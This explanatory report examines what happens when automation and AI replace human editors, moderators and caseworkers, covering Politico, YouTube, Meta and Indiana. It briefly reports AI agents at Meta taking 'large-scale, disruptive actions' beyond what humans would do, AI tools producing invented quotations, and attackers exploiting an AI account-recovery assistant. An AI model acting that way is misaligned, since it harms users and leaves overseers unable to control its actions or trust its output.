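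The political news organization Politico introduced two AI products in 2024 without asking its many editors to check the output. Live Summaries posted running accounts of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers and cited the work of Politico's journalists.

The journalists' union took Politico to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken its contract with them, which required notice, bargaining and human oversight. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that the summaries appeared near the top of the homepage without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. Report-Builder's reports had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors". The arbitrator also called some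 of that material "erroneous and even absurd", as quoted in Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*.

In one of the union's examples, a summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people, according to Talking Biz News. The union says Politico removed these errors without issuing a correction. A copy editor who knew the style guide would have caught the phrase almost automatically.

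Politico argued that the products were experimental and outside its usual news work, according to *Politico AI Rollout Triggers Contract Violation Ruling*, a post by AI CERTs, which sells AI training. The arbitrator disagreed, reasoning that summarising a live event is newsgathering whichever department runs the software. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

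Most of these details come from the winning side, and the decision depended on a contract, so there is no error rate to compare with Politico's ordinary coverage. Still, it is fairly clear that there was no review. Politico had not dismissed the editors, so a staff count would not have revealed the change.

### Invented quotations in 2026

In April 2026, The New York Times published a quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, appeared to call on "turncoats" in Parliament to resign their seats that night. Poilievre had not said this. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, which the reporter used. He did say, in a different speech, that voters should be able to petition to remove members who switch parties.

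The Times corrected the article on May 1, more than two weeks after publication. It said in a note that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned". That is true, but the paper's other checks also seem to have had little chance of catching the error. Newspaper editors usually trust a reporter's quotations, and this quotation was in character and on topic. An editor would have had to go back to the speech to find a reason to doubt it.

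Much the same failure occurred at Ars Technica, a technology site. Its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, wanted to pull quotations from a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. When one AI tool would not process the post, Edwards pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why, and got paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He was ill at the time and did not compare them with the original post, although it was public and checking would have taken a minute or two.

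Ars Technica fired Edwards. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site's rules now forbid reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material they attribute to a named source. The rule is sensible, but it depends on reporters following it, and the site already had a written AI policy when Edwards made the mistake.

There is no sign that either publication had eliminated or reduced its editing for these stories. But editors could not really check quotations unless they had the source in front of them.

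Some other publishers seem to have skipped the final reading. In May the Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping with a chatbot's editing advice still in the middle, where anyone who read the finished article would have noticed it. The advice included an offer of two more subheadings to keep up the "authoritative, broadsheet pace". The Telegraph removed the paragraph and declined to comment.

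Some publishers now work at a pace that makes careful reading unlikely. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one person produces most of the business site, at more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to write and check each story. CNET's trial, by comparison, produced about one story a day.

### What editors caught

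Lists like Tobitt's cannot show how often review fails, because they collect failures, and a mistake that an editor fixes before publication usually goes unreported. A few successes did become public, and they involved more than reading the draft.

The Grind, a magazine in Toronto, delayed an issue in June 2025 after finding that the writer of a piece about two local restaurants was not in Canada. Its editors then reviewed the other articles they had commissioned and suspected that AI had written seven of them. When they asked the writers for their sources, some gave fake phone numbers and addresses. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at another Toronto publication, The Local, grew suspicious of a freelancer's pitch and contacted people quoted in the freelancer's earlier work, who said they had never spoken to the writer. The Guardian and three other publications had already run articles by the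 same freelancer, which they later took down.

Wired made a similar mistake in May 2025, when it published an AI-fabricated story from a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. The magazine normally gives a first-time contributor's work a full fact-check and a second edit by someone more senior, but it admitted that this story had not properly gone through either.

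## What happened when YouTube and Facebook sent their moderators home in 2020?

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent moderators home because the Covid-19 pandemic had made their offices unsafe, not because the software was ready to take over. Both companies already published quarterly figures on what they removed, so outsiders can compare the months before and after. That makes this case closer to an experiment than those of MSN and CNET, which chose to automate and had not published earlier error rates for comparison.

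### From flagging videos to removing them

By 2020, YouTube had for years found most of the videos it removed with machine-learning software from before the chatbot era. In the last quarter of 2017, the software was the first to flag 6.7 million of the roughly 8 million videos removed. But a flag normally sent the video to a human reviewer, who decided whether it broke a rule and spared material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the software acts alone only when it is very likely to be right, mainly on spam and on new copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected.

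YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says reviewers cleared "millions" of these flagged videos each quarter, at a time when YouTube was removing about six million. The false alarms were partly deliberate. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* says the company had set the software to flag anything that might break a rule, which works well as long as somebody checks the results.

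In March 2020 YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review. It warned that some harmless videos would disappear and that appeals would take longer. YouTube normally gives a channel a strike if it breaks the rules again after a first warning, and closes the channel after three strikes in 90 days. After the change, it stopped giving strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident that they broke a rule. Twitter similarly promised not to suspend anyone permanently on the basis of automated decisions alone, as Michigan Public (2020) reported.

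It is not clear how many of YouTube's roughly 10,000 reviewers stopped work. Tubefilter (2020), a trade site for online video, asked the company in September but did not report an answer.

### Nearly twice the removals, four times the reinstatements

The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter after YouTube and Facebook sent their moderators home. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals from YouTube's enforcement reports, and the percentages here are calculated from those totals.

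| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Some reports give a lower number of removals for the first quarter. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, the only figure consistent with YouTube's statement that removals "more than" doubled. But the research company WARC (2020) also found 6.1 million in the enforcement report, so the increase was probably 87%.

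Even that exaggerates the change, because WARC also noted that removals in the first quarter were about two million below normal. YouTube removed almost nine million videos in the second quarter of 2019, when its reviewers were at work, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). The increase from that quarter was only 27%.

The success rate of appeals is better evidence, because it doesn't automatically rise when YouTube removes more videos. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reports a rate of about 22% at the end of 2019, although YouTube later changed how it counted appeals. The rate then doubled in a single quarter. Before the pandemic, appeal reviewers were usually checking another person's decision. Now they were often the first people at YouTube to see the video, so they were finding mistakes that their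 colleagues would have caught earlier.

Appeals rose by 159,000 from the previous quarter, and reinstatements rose by 120,000. If the usual number of appeals succeeded at the usual rate, about three in four of the additional appeals were justified.

### How many of the removals were wrong?

Uploaders appealed only about 3% of the removals, and those who appeal are not a random sample, so it doesn't follow that half of all the removals were wrong. People who know they posted spam have little reason to appeal, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 3.2 million of the removed videos were spam.

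The 161,000 reinstatements suggest a wrongful removal rate of at least about 1.4%. This figure is approximate because YouTube had removed some of the reinstated videos in the previous quarter. The true rate was almost certainly higher, because many people whose videos were wrongly removed would not have appealed. Most of the videos had hardly any viewers, and without a strike on their channel, uploaders had less to gain from an appeal.

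How much higher depends on how often unappealed removals were wrong, which nobody can check. If they were wrong a tenth as often as appealed ones, about 6% of all removals were mistakes. If they were wrong a fifth as often, about 11% were. YouTube could have estimated the rate by having people check a random sample of removed videos, but it published no such estimate.

The change in the reinstatement rate between the quarters is easier to interpret than the rate itself. Reinstatements doubled as a share of removals, while the share of removals that people appealed barely changed. If uploaders were about as willing to appeal as before, the error rate roughly doubled and the number of wrongful removals roughly quadrupled. The increase would be larger if the pause in strikes discouraged appeals.

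### Choosing which mistake to make

Suppose the software scores 1,000 flagged videos by how likely they are to break a rule. It gives high scores to 600, of which 570 really do, and middling scores to the other 400, of which 160 do. (The numbers are invented.)

With a high threshold, the platform removes only the 600. It takes down 30 harmless videos and leaves 160 bad ones up, for 190 mistakes. With a low threshold, it removes all 1,000, so no bad videos stay up but 270 harmless ones come down. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the software removes the 600 and reviewers judge the 400 doubtful videos, getting nine in ten right, 54 harmless videos come down and 16 bad ones stay up, for 70 mistakes. Reviewers do better because they watch the videos and notice things the score doesn't capture. More accurate software would help too, but YouTube could hardly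 produce that in a few weeks.

YouTube described its decision in much the same terms. It could have reduced automated flagging to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Instead it chose over-enforcement, letting the software "cast a wider net" and accepting that some harmless videos would be removed.

YouTube went furthest on violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy and removals more than tripled. TheWrap reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The child safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. The choice was defensible for these two subjects because YouTube can restore a video but cannot undo harm to a child, though the mistaken removals hurt uploaders.

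Viewers may not have been any safer, however. YouTube has people judge a sample of watched videos to estimate what share of all views went to videos that broke its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, that share was 0.17% to 0.20% in the first quarter and 0.18% to 0.21% in the second. So viewers encountered rule-breaking videos about as often as before, even though YouTube was removing nearly twice as many videos.

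Exposure might have risen if YouTube had not removed more videos, or the additional removals might have been mostly videos that few people would have watched. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that over 80% of the videos removed that quarter had fewer than ten views (interview reposted in Low, 2020, *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*). The staff shortage also weakened the exposure estimate, because YouTube did not have enough reviewers to judge the whole sample for two weeks on either side of April 1.

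### Facebook acted on fewer posts about suicide

Facebook could not have its moderators continue their work from home. In Facebook's *March 18 2020 press call transcript* (2020), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the moderators worked for outside contractors, that some of what they saw was private, and that looking at posts about suicide for hours required the counselling and compulsory breaks the offices provided. Facebook therefore moved the work on suicide, child exploitation and terrorism to its own full-time employees. Zuckerberg said it was assigning more people to this work because he worried that isolation would make depression worse.

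Facebook still acted on far fewer posts about suicide and self-injury that spring. On Instagram, the number fell by 79%. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) covers the fall. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) and Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021), the company's next two enforcement reports, cover the recovery.

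| Posts acted on in 2020 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million | not given |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, attributes the second-quarter falls to the shortage of reviewers. He explains that reviewers both judge this material and help the software find identical or nearly identical copies. One missing decision could therefore leave many copies up. Facebook also credited the rise in suicide-related removals in the last quarter of the year to having more reviewers. The numbers fell when the reviewers left and rose when they returned, which is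 fairly good evidence that the reviewers made the difference.

These figures have some problems. On Facebook itself, the number had already dropped from 5 million at the end of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter, which was nearly over when the moderators went home. Facebook also broadened its rules on graphic suicide content later in the year, which would have added to the recovery. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that Facebook removed some suicide-related posts in the second quarter but filed them as violent content, and moved them to the right category only after it regained some reviewers in September. The real fall was therefore smaller than the table suggests, but Meta does not say by how much.

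Child exploitation shows how uneven the effect was. Actions halved on Instagram but rose on Facebook, from 8.6 million to 9.5 million.

Facebook's software removed far more of some kinds of content, so Tubefilter's contrast between YouTube removing too much and Facebook removing too little is too simple. Facebook's actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in the same quarter, which Rosen credits to better detection in several languages. Some of those removals were probably wrong too, but there is almost no appeals data to show it.

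WITNESS's *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020) quotes Facebook telling users that they could register disagreement but that it "likely won't review content a second time". Rosen says that Facebook looked at many of these complaints and restored posts where appropriate. But Facebook left complaints without a promised review out of its statistics, and the number of appeals it reported fell to almost nothing. According to Gizmodo, Facebook restored 533,000 posts removed under its terrorism rules even though nobody had appealed, so its systems were clearly making mistakes. YouTube's errors look worse partly because YouTube put extra people on appeals and published the results.

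### What else changed that spring

People were also using the platforms more. Zuckerberg reported surges in use, and YouTube's comment removals tripled from 694 million to 2.1 billion. Human reviewers can't have checked most of those comments even before the pandemic, so more activity or more spam may explain much of that rise. It probably explains some of the extra video removals too. But more uploads alone would not make an appeal twice as likely to succeed.

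Changes in behaviour are harder to rule out. People stuck at home may have posted more of the stunts and challenges that confuse software, and they had more time to appeal. But the share of removals they appealed stayed nearly constant, which is weak evidence against the idea that the extra time led to more appeals.

YouTube's rules were also changing. In March it was already removing videos that discouraged people from seeking medical treatment, and new rules tend to produce disputed cases. Its stricter rules on hate speech and harassment dated from 2019, so they applied in both quarters. They also affected too few videos to matter much here, since Wojcicki counted just over 100,000 removals for hate and harassment in a quarter in *My mid-year update to the YouTube community*.

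A more serious problem is that YouTube lost reviewers and accepted lower accuracy on some subjects at the same time, so the doubled success rate of appeals reflects both changes. Facebook had similarly replaced its Trending editors and weakened their rules together in 2016. If YouTube had set its software to remove videos more cautiously, it might have made few additional wrongful removals but left up more videos that broke its rules. The appeals figures would not have included those videos.

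Both companies predicted the problems in March, before they had any of these numbers, so they are less likely to have invented the reviewer shortage afterwards as an excuse.

### The reviewers return

In September 2020 YouTube began bringing back more of its reviewers. Mohan told the Financial Times that the software could identify videos that might be harmful but was often not as good at deciding which of them to remove. He said people made more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. He still valued the software's speed, since over half of the 11 million videos had come down before anyone watched them.

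YouTube still divides the work this way. As of 2026, it says that software may decide alone when it has high confidence, but that in most cases a trained person evaluates the video before any action is taken. Removals have since passed the 2020 record, reaching about 12.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*.

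The share of YouTube appeals that succeeded fell from 25% in early 2020 to 15% in a later quarter, apparently the last of 2024. In that later quarter, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos and reinstated 72,301 after 482,453 appeals, according to the appeals page of Google's *Transparency Report*. The return of human reviewers can explain only part of the drop, because the software also had four more years to improve.

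## What has happened at Meta since AI began replacing moderators?

Facebook sent its moderators home in 2020 because of the pandemic, before its software was ready to do their work. In March 2026 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would replace many of its moderators with AI, and promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. These systems are large language models, which are far more capable than the software Facebook had in 2020.

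By November, Meta was reporting that its AI moderation systems made fewer mistakes than people did, while some of its employees were calling the change a mess.

### The plan speeds up

Meta was already testing language models on moderation in 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the models were better than its existing mix of automation and human review at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities.

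Meta said in March that it would deploy the new systems "over the next few years" and gradually rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early results that Meta published, one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Another cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

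By June the timetable looked much shorter. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same report but dates the replacement of half the requests to 2025. If that date is right, Meta had replaced much of its human review before it announced the programme.

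Both percentages measure moderation work, not jobs. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes a plan to replace 90% of Meta's content moderation, but the target covers only some types of content. The 50% refers to requests for human review, so it excludes the much larger number of posts that software already handled alone.

People at Meta told the Financial Times that the company was mainly trying to save money, potentially billions of dollars a year, to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied this and said it was trying to improve quality. Meta could easily have had both motives, but a company that needs the savings has less reason to wait for convincing test results.

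On May 20, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and it moved another 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises a Reuters investigation into Project OT, Meta's plan for the cuts. Meta had considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and making a second round of cuts in November. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called off the second round hours before the first. Meta confirmed the 60% figure but said it applied only to scenarios for certain teams.

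The 8,000 job cuts don't show how many moderators Meta lost, because Project OT also covered engineers, designers and managers. APC reports that the May layoffs included people from the integrity teams, which deal with harmful content, but gives no number. Many moderators work for contractors, so they would not appear in Meta's own staff count. heise expected these contractors to lose work first, as Meta let their contracts run out.

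### Meta's test results

Meta told the Guardian in November that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more real violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement at length. These averages are Meta's main evidence. If they are right, Meta has reduced both over-enforcement and under-enforcement, whereas YouTube had to trade one against the other in 2020.

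The statement leaves out how many posts Meta tested, in which languages, and how experienced the human reviewers were. It is also unclear whether "13 percent fewer mistakes" refers to the number of mistakes or to the error rate. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break a rule and 100 are harmless. An AI that finds 10% more violations correctly removes 990. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it also removes 87 harmless posts. But if its error rate is 13% lower, 8.7% of its removals are wrong instead of 10%. That is about 94 harmless posts, so the number of people with a legitimate complaint falls by only 6%.

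It is also not certain which model Meta tested. The two numbers Meta called its latest results in November are the same ones heise reported in June. Around that time, Meta was telling staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The averages may therefore come partly from a model Meta no longer uses for moderation.

The 13% average is also far smaller than the result Meta highlighted in March, that its AI made over 60% fewer mistakes on adult sexual solicitation. If both results hold, the AI must have improved much less on some other subjects, and it may have done worse than people on a few.

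Meta's regular enforcement figures are probably better evidence than these tests, because they cover what its systems did on the live platforms. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Meta also estimates that nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of what people viewed on Facebook at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and it attributes the drop to language models.

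In the first few months of the programme, the average quality of removals did not fall, and on Instagram it probably rose. This counts against the claim that Meta's moderation as a whole has broken down. However, the figures end in June, and the Guardian's sources described conditions in November.

### What employees and outside monitors report

The Guardian's sources said the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. One repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before discovering that Meta had disbanded them. Another said that even users who know someone at Meta find it very hard to reach a person who can fix a complicated case.

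Summaries of the Guardian's report disagree about how much the remaining teams have shrunk. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says the layoffs cut some teams by half or two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré says some have half or two-thirds of their staff left. After the largest cut, a team of 30 would have 10 people by the first account and 15 by the second. Either loss would be severe if the workload stayed the same.

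Meta replied that people can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. That doesn't contradict the employees, who were complaining about what happens after somebody appeals. An appeal does little good if nobody with the time and authority to reverse the decision sees it. The Financial Times' sources also said the models had hidden some harmless posts and removed others. A user whose post is hidden may assume that nobody liked it and not know there is a decision to appeal.

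Those sources also thought that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate ways to measure how the models performed, which Meta disputes.

The employees are anonymous, and some may fear for their own jobs. They also probably hear about failures far more often than successes, since users don't contact Meta to report that the software made the right decision. This makes them poor judges of the overall error rate, but they are well placed to know whether a team still exists. The reports of disbanded teams and unanswered appeals are more convincing than their general verdict on the AI.

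Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, provides the only outside count. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24. The monthly average rose roughly sixfold, from about 18 to about 110.

The increase is notable, but the totals don't show what caused it. Some of the accounts may have broken Meta's rules, and people rather than AI may have taken some of them down. A monitoring group counts only the cases it hears about, so its total also rises as more people learn where to report them. Monitors saw restrictions surge around major political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the US, and such events might have increased takedowns under the old system too. The six months also include January and February, before Meta announced the programme.

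### How an average can improve while some users do worse

Meta's averages and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 decisions, 950 of them in widely spoken languages and 50 in smaller ones, and get 10% wrong in each group. Then an AI takes over and gets 8% wrong in the large languages but 22% wrong in the small ones. (These numbers are invented.)

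| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 950 | 95 | 76 |
| Smaller languages | 50 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, as Meta reports, but more than twice as many in the smaller languages. An employee who handles complaints in one of those languages would correctly notice a sharp decline in accuracy.

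Meta could settle much of this by publishing error rates for each language. It says that it measures correct removals by sampling posts in multiple languages, and that it is confident the resulting global estimate is representative. A few large languages can still dominate a representative estimate. Meta also claims that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but a system can cover a language without moderating posts in it well.

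Political and journalistic accounts raise a similar problem because they are so few. Even if all 657 takedowns that Repro Uncensored counted were mistakes, they would be far too few to affect an average over hundreds of millions of removals. Meta's measure also covers posts, whereas Repro Uncensored counted accounts. Losing an account is usually much worse than losing a post, because the owner also loses followers and past work.

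In the first half of 2025, Meta left highly sensitive content about activism and journalism to its most specialised reviewers, according to its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. No public information shows whether those reviewers were among the people Meta has since cut. If they were, the effect on activists could be serious without showing up in the averages.

Meta's measurements might completely miss correlated errors, which the AI and the people checking it tend to make on the same posts. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may have picked up the reviewers' misunderstandings, such as mistaking a harmless local expression for an insult. If the people who label Meta's test samples share a misunderstanding, they will mark the AI's mistake as a correct removal.

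The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, wants companies to run regular audits based on how their models actually perform. The Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* also calls for independent oversight, whether people or AI do the moderating. According to Meta, the Board has begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts. That review could be more useful than another average, since accounts are where outside monitors report the sharpest increase.

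### One in a thousand or one in ten?

Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts, and Meta counted "hundreds of billions" of posts that quarter.

The percentage is so small mainly because almost all posts are things like holiday photos and birthday messages that no moderator would consider removing. We can therefore learn very little from it about how carefully Meta judges the posts it removes. Similarly, a court could wrongly convict one defendant in ten and still have wrongly convicted less than 0.1% of the population.

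To judge the accuracy of removals, one has to divide by the number of removals:

error rate among removals = wrongful removals ÷ all removals

By this measure, about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta openly gives both statistics in the same paragraph, but headlines have tended to use the smaller one. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) is one example. It also reports Meta's counts for the quarter, which were more than 36.5 million such mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

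Together that is about 53 million mistakes in three months, or more than 570,000 a day. The total is well below the maximum implied by "less than 0.1%". But if AI had made 13% fewer mistakes that quarter, about 46 million would have remained. A system can therefore be better than people on average and still make millions of bad decisions for reporters and campaigners to publicise.

The number of mistakes can also fall because a company removes less. After Meta narrowed its enforcement in January 2025, its quarterly spam removals on Facebook dropped from 730 million to 366 million. Removals of hateful posts fell to 3.4 million, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A decline in total mistakes since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that AI moderates better than people.

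Quarterly averages can also hide short failures, such as the bug that more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025. Meta says only that the bug lasted for "a very brief period", and has not disclosed what kind of software failed. Doubling the previous quarter's rate would add at least 570,000 wrongful removals a day. If the bug lasted two days, it would have added only about 2% to the quarter's total, so Meta could accurately report that its error rate was otherwise steady.

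The bug came months before the March announcement, so it is not evidence about the new programme. It does illustrate a risk of automating more decisions, because a fault in the software can affect every post it processes, not just those in one moderator's queue.

### Instagram's account-recovery failure

In its March announcement, Meta also launched an AI support assistant that answers questions about Facebook and Instagram and can carry out some requests, such as resetting a password. It typically responds in under five seconds. Meta had begun offering it to some people who were locked out of their accounts.

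From about April 17, attackers used Meta's AI-assisted recovery system to take over Instagram accounts. According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), Meta discovered the problem on May 31 and told Maine's attorney general that it had affected 20,225 accounts. One of them was the Obama White House's dormant account.

The system had failed to confirm that the person requesting a new password owned the account. Once inside, an attacker could read private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were safe. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* that Meta then switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. Meta also promised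 to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to look for similar faults elsewhere on its platforms.

Meta told the attorney general that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". This is plausible, since the AI may have understood the requests and passed them on correctly to ordinary software that should have rejected them. Meta built and connected both parts, so the distinction hardly matters to the people who lost their accounts. Preventing a repeat does depend on it, because a more capable AI would not make up for a check missing from other software.

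Meta's promise to wait until AI outperformed its current methods covered content moderation, not the support assistant. As evidence for the assistant, Meta said in March that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. That feedback might not reveal account takeovers, because an attacker who had just taken over an account would presumably have been satisfied too.

Whittaker notes that the failure became public soon after Meta laid off thousands of people in May. The attacks had begun about a month before the layoffs, so the layoffs did not create the fault. At most, they slowed Meta's response in the last days of May.

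An earlier change could be more relevant. For years, teams of people reviewed Meta's new features for privacy and safety risks before launch, but in 2025 the company planned to hand much of this work to AI, according to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). A human reviewer might well have asked how the assistant would verify who was requesting a new password. But no public evidence shows who or what reviewed the assistant, so this is only a possibility.

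Meta's engineers also had trouble with AI that spring. The Next Web reports that an internal post in April warned that unchecked AI agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year. Nothing published connects those agents to the Instagram bug, but the increase suggests that Meta had a wider problem with checking its software.

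### Would a human agent have stopped it?

A support agent who had to ask for proof of ownership would probably have turned most of the attackers away. The check is quick and requires no special judgment. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that attackers have long tricked human support staff into handing over accounts. An agent might also have relied on the same faulty software, and would have had little reason to question a request that appeared on screen as having passed the identity check.

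People might have been more useful for noticing the pattern. The attackers took over an average of 460 accounts a day between April 17 and May 31, although many of the takeovers may have come near the end. At ten minutes each, handling their requests would have kept about ten agents busy full time. Ten agents in one office who did nothing else would surely have become suspicious. If Meta had spread the requests over thousands of agents, each would have seen one every week or two, and probably no one would have noticed.

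The assistant may not have replaced human agents. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, Instagram already had notoriously poor human support, and users could spend weeks dealing with an automated ticketing system to recover an account. If so, the old process protected accounts partly by being slow and unhelpful. Meta made recovery much faster but left out the check needed to keep it safe.

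The Instagram failure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing human reviewers. Meta let software hand over accounts without making sure that the software verified the owner. The most reliable remedy is to put that check in the code, so that no one can persuade an AI or a helpful employee to skip it.

### TikTok and X

TikTok has continued cutting moderators since its layoffs in London. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, the department responsible for moderation. It had already made several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Without error rates from before and after the cuts, it is unclear whether moderation got worse.

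X, formerly Twitter, dismantled much of its trust and safety operation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. According to APC, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, then found that derogatory terms for gay men had become 58% more common on the platform and those for transgender people 62% more common. X sued the group in 2023, and a court dismissed the case the following year.

The increases are large, but the staff cuts may explain only part of them. Musk was also letting suspended users back onto X and calling moderation censorship, and both would probably have increased abuse even with a full team of moderators. The group counted words, so its figures include posts that Musk may have been willing to leave up.

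## What happened when governments took caseworkers out of benefit decisions?

Benefit agencies offer better evidence than social media platforms, although the agencies used much simpler software. The systems in Indiana, Michigan and Australia mostly compared records and followed fixed rules. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said Australia's scheme was "not technically an AI system".

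These cases are still useful for judging AI because the agencies removed people from a very large number of decisions, and later reviews counted what happened to the claimants. Indiana also has a comparison group, since about a third of its counties kept their caseworkers.

### How Indiana became an experiment

Until 2007, families in Indiana applied for benefits through a local caseworker, who met them in person and guided them through the process. Governor Mitch Daniels complained that this system was full of errors and fraud. The worry about fraud had some basis, as one caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000 in food and cash assistance. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals remotely, online and by phone.

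IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. It performed so badly that the state halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. For two years, then, Indiana's counties handled the same benefits in different ways. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) used this difference to measure the system's effect, with records on nearly three million recipients.

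The study compared how enrolment changed in counties that kept their caseworkers and counties that moved to IBM's system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of people on food assistance per thousand residents rises from 100 to 112 in the first group and falls from 100 to 95 in the second. Enrolment in the IBM counties fell only 5%, but it would probably have risen to 112 if they had kept their caseworkers, and 95 is about 15% below that.

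The adjustment made a big difference in Indiana, because a recession was pushing enrolment up. In the counties that switched in March and May 2008, the share of residents on food assistance fell by 3% or less in the first six months, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed much of the damage.

A case report can establish that a system wrongly cut off a particular person, but not how many people would have lost their benefits anyway. Wu and Meyer can estimate that number by comparing counties that switched with counties that had not, as long as both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This isn't guaranteed, because Indiana did not choose the counties at random, and those that switched were poorer and more rural.

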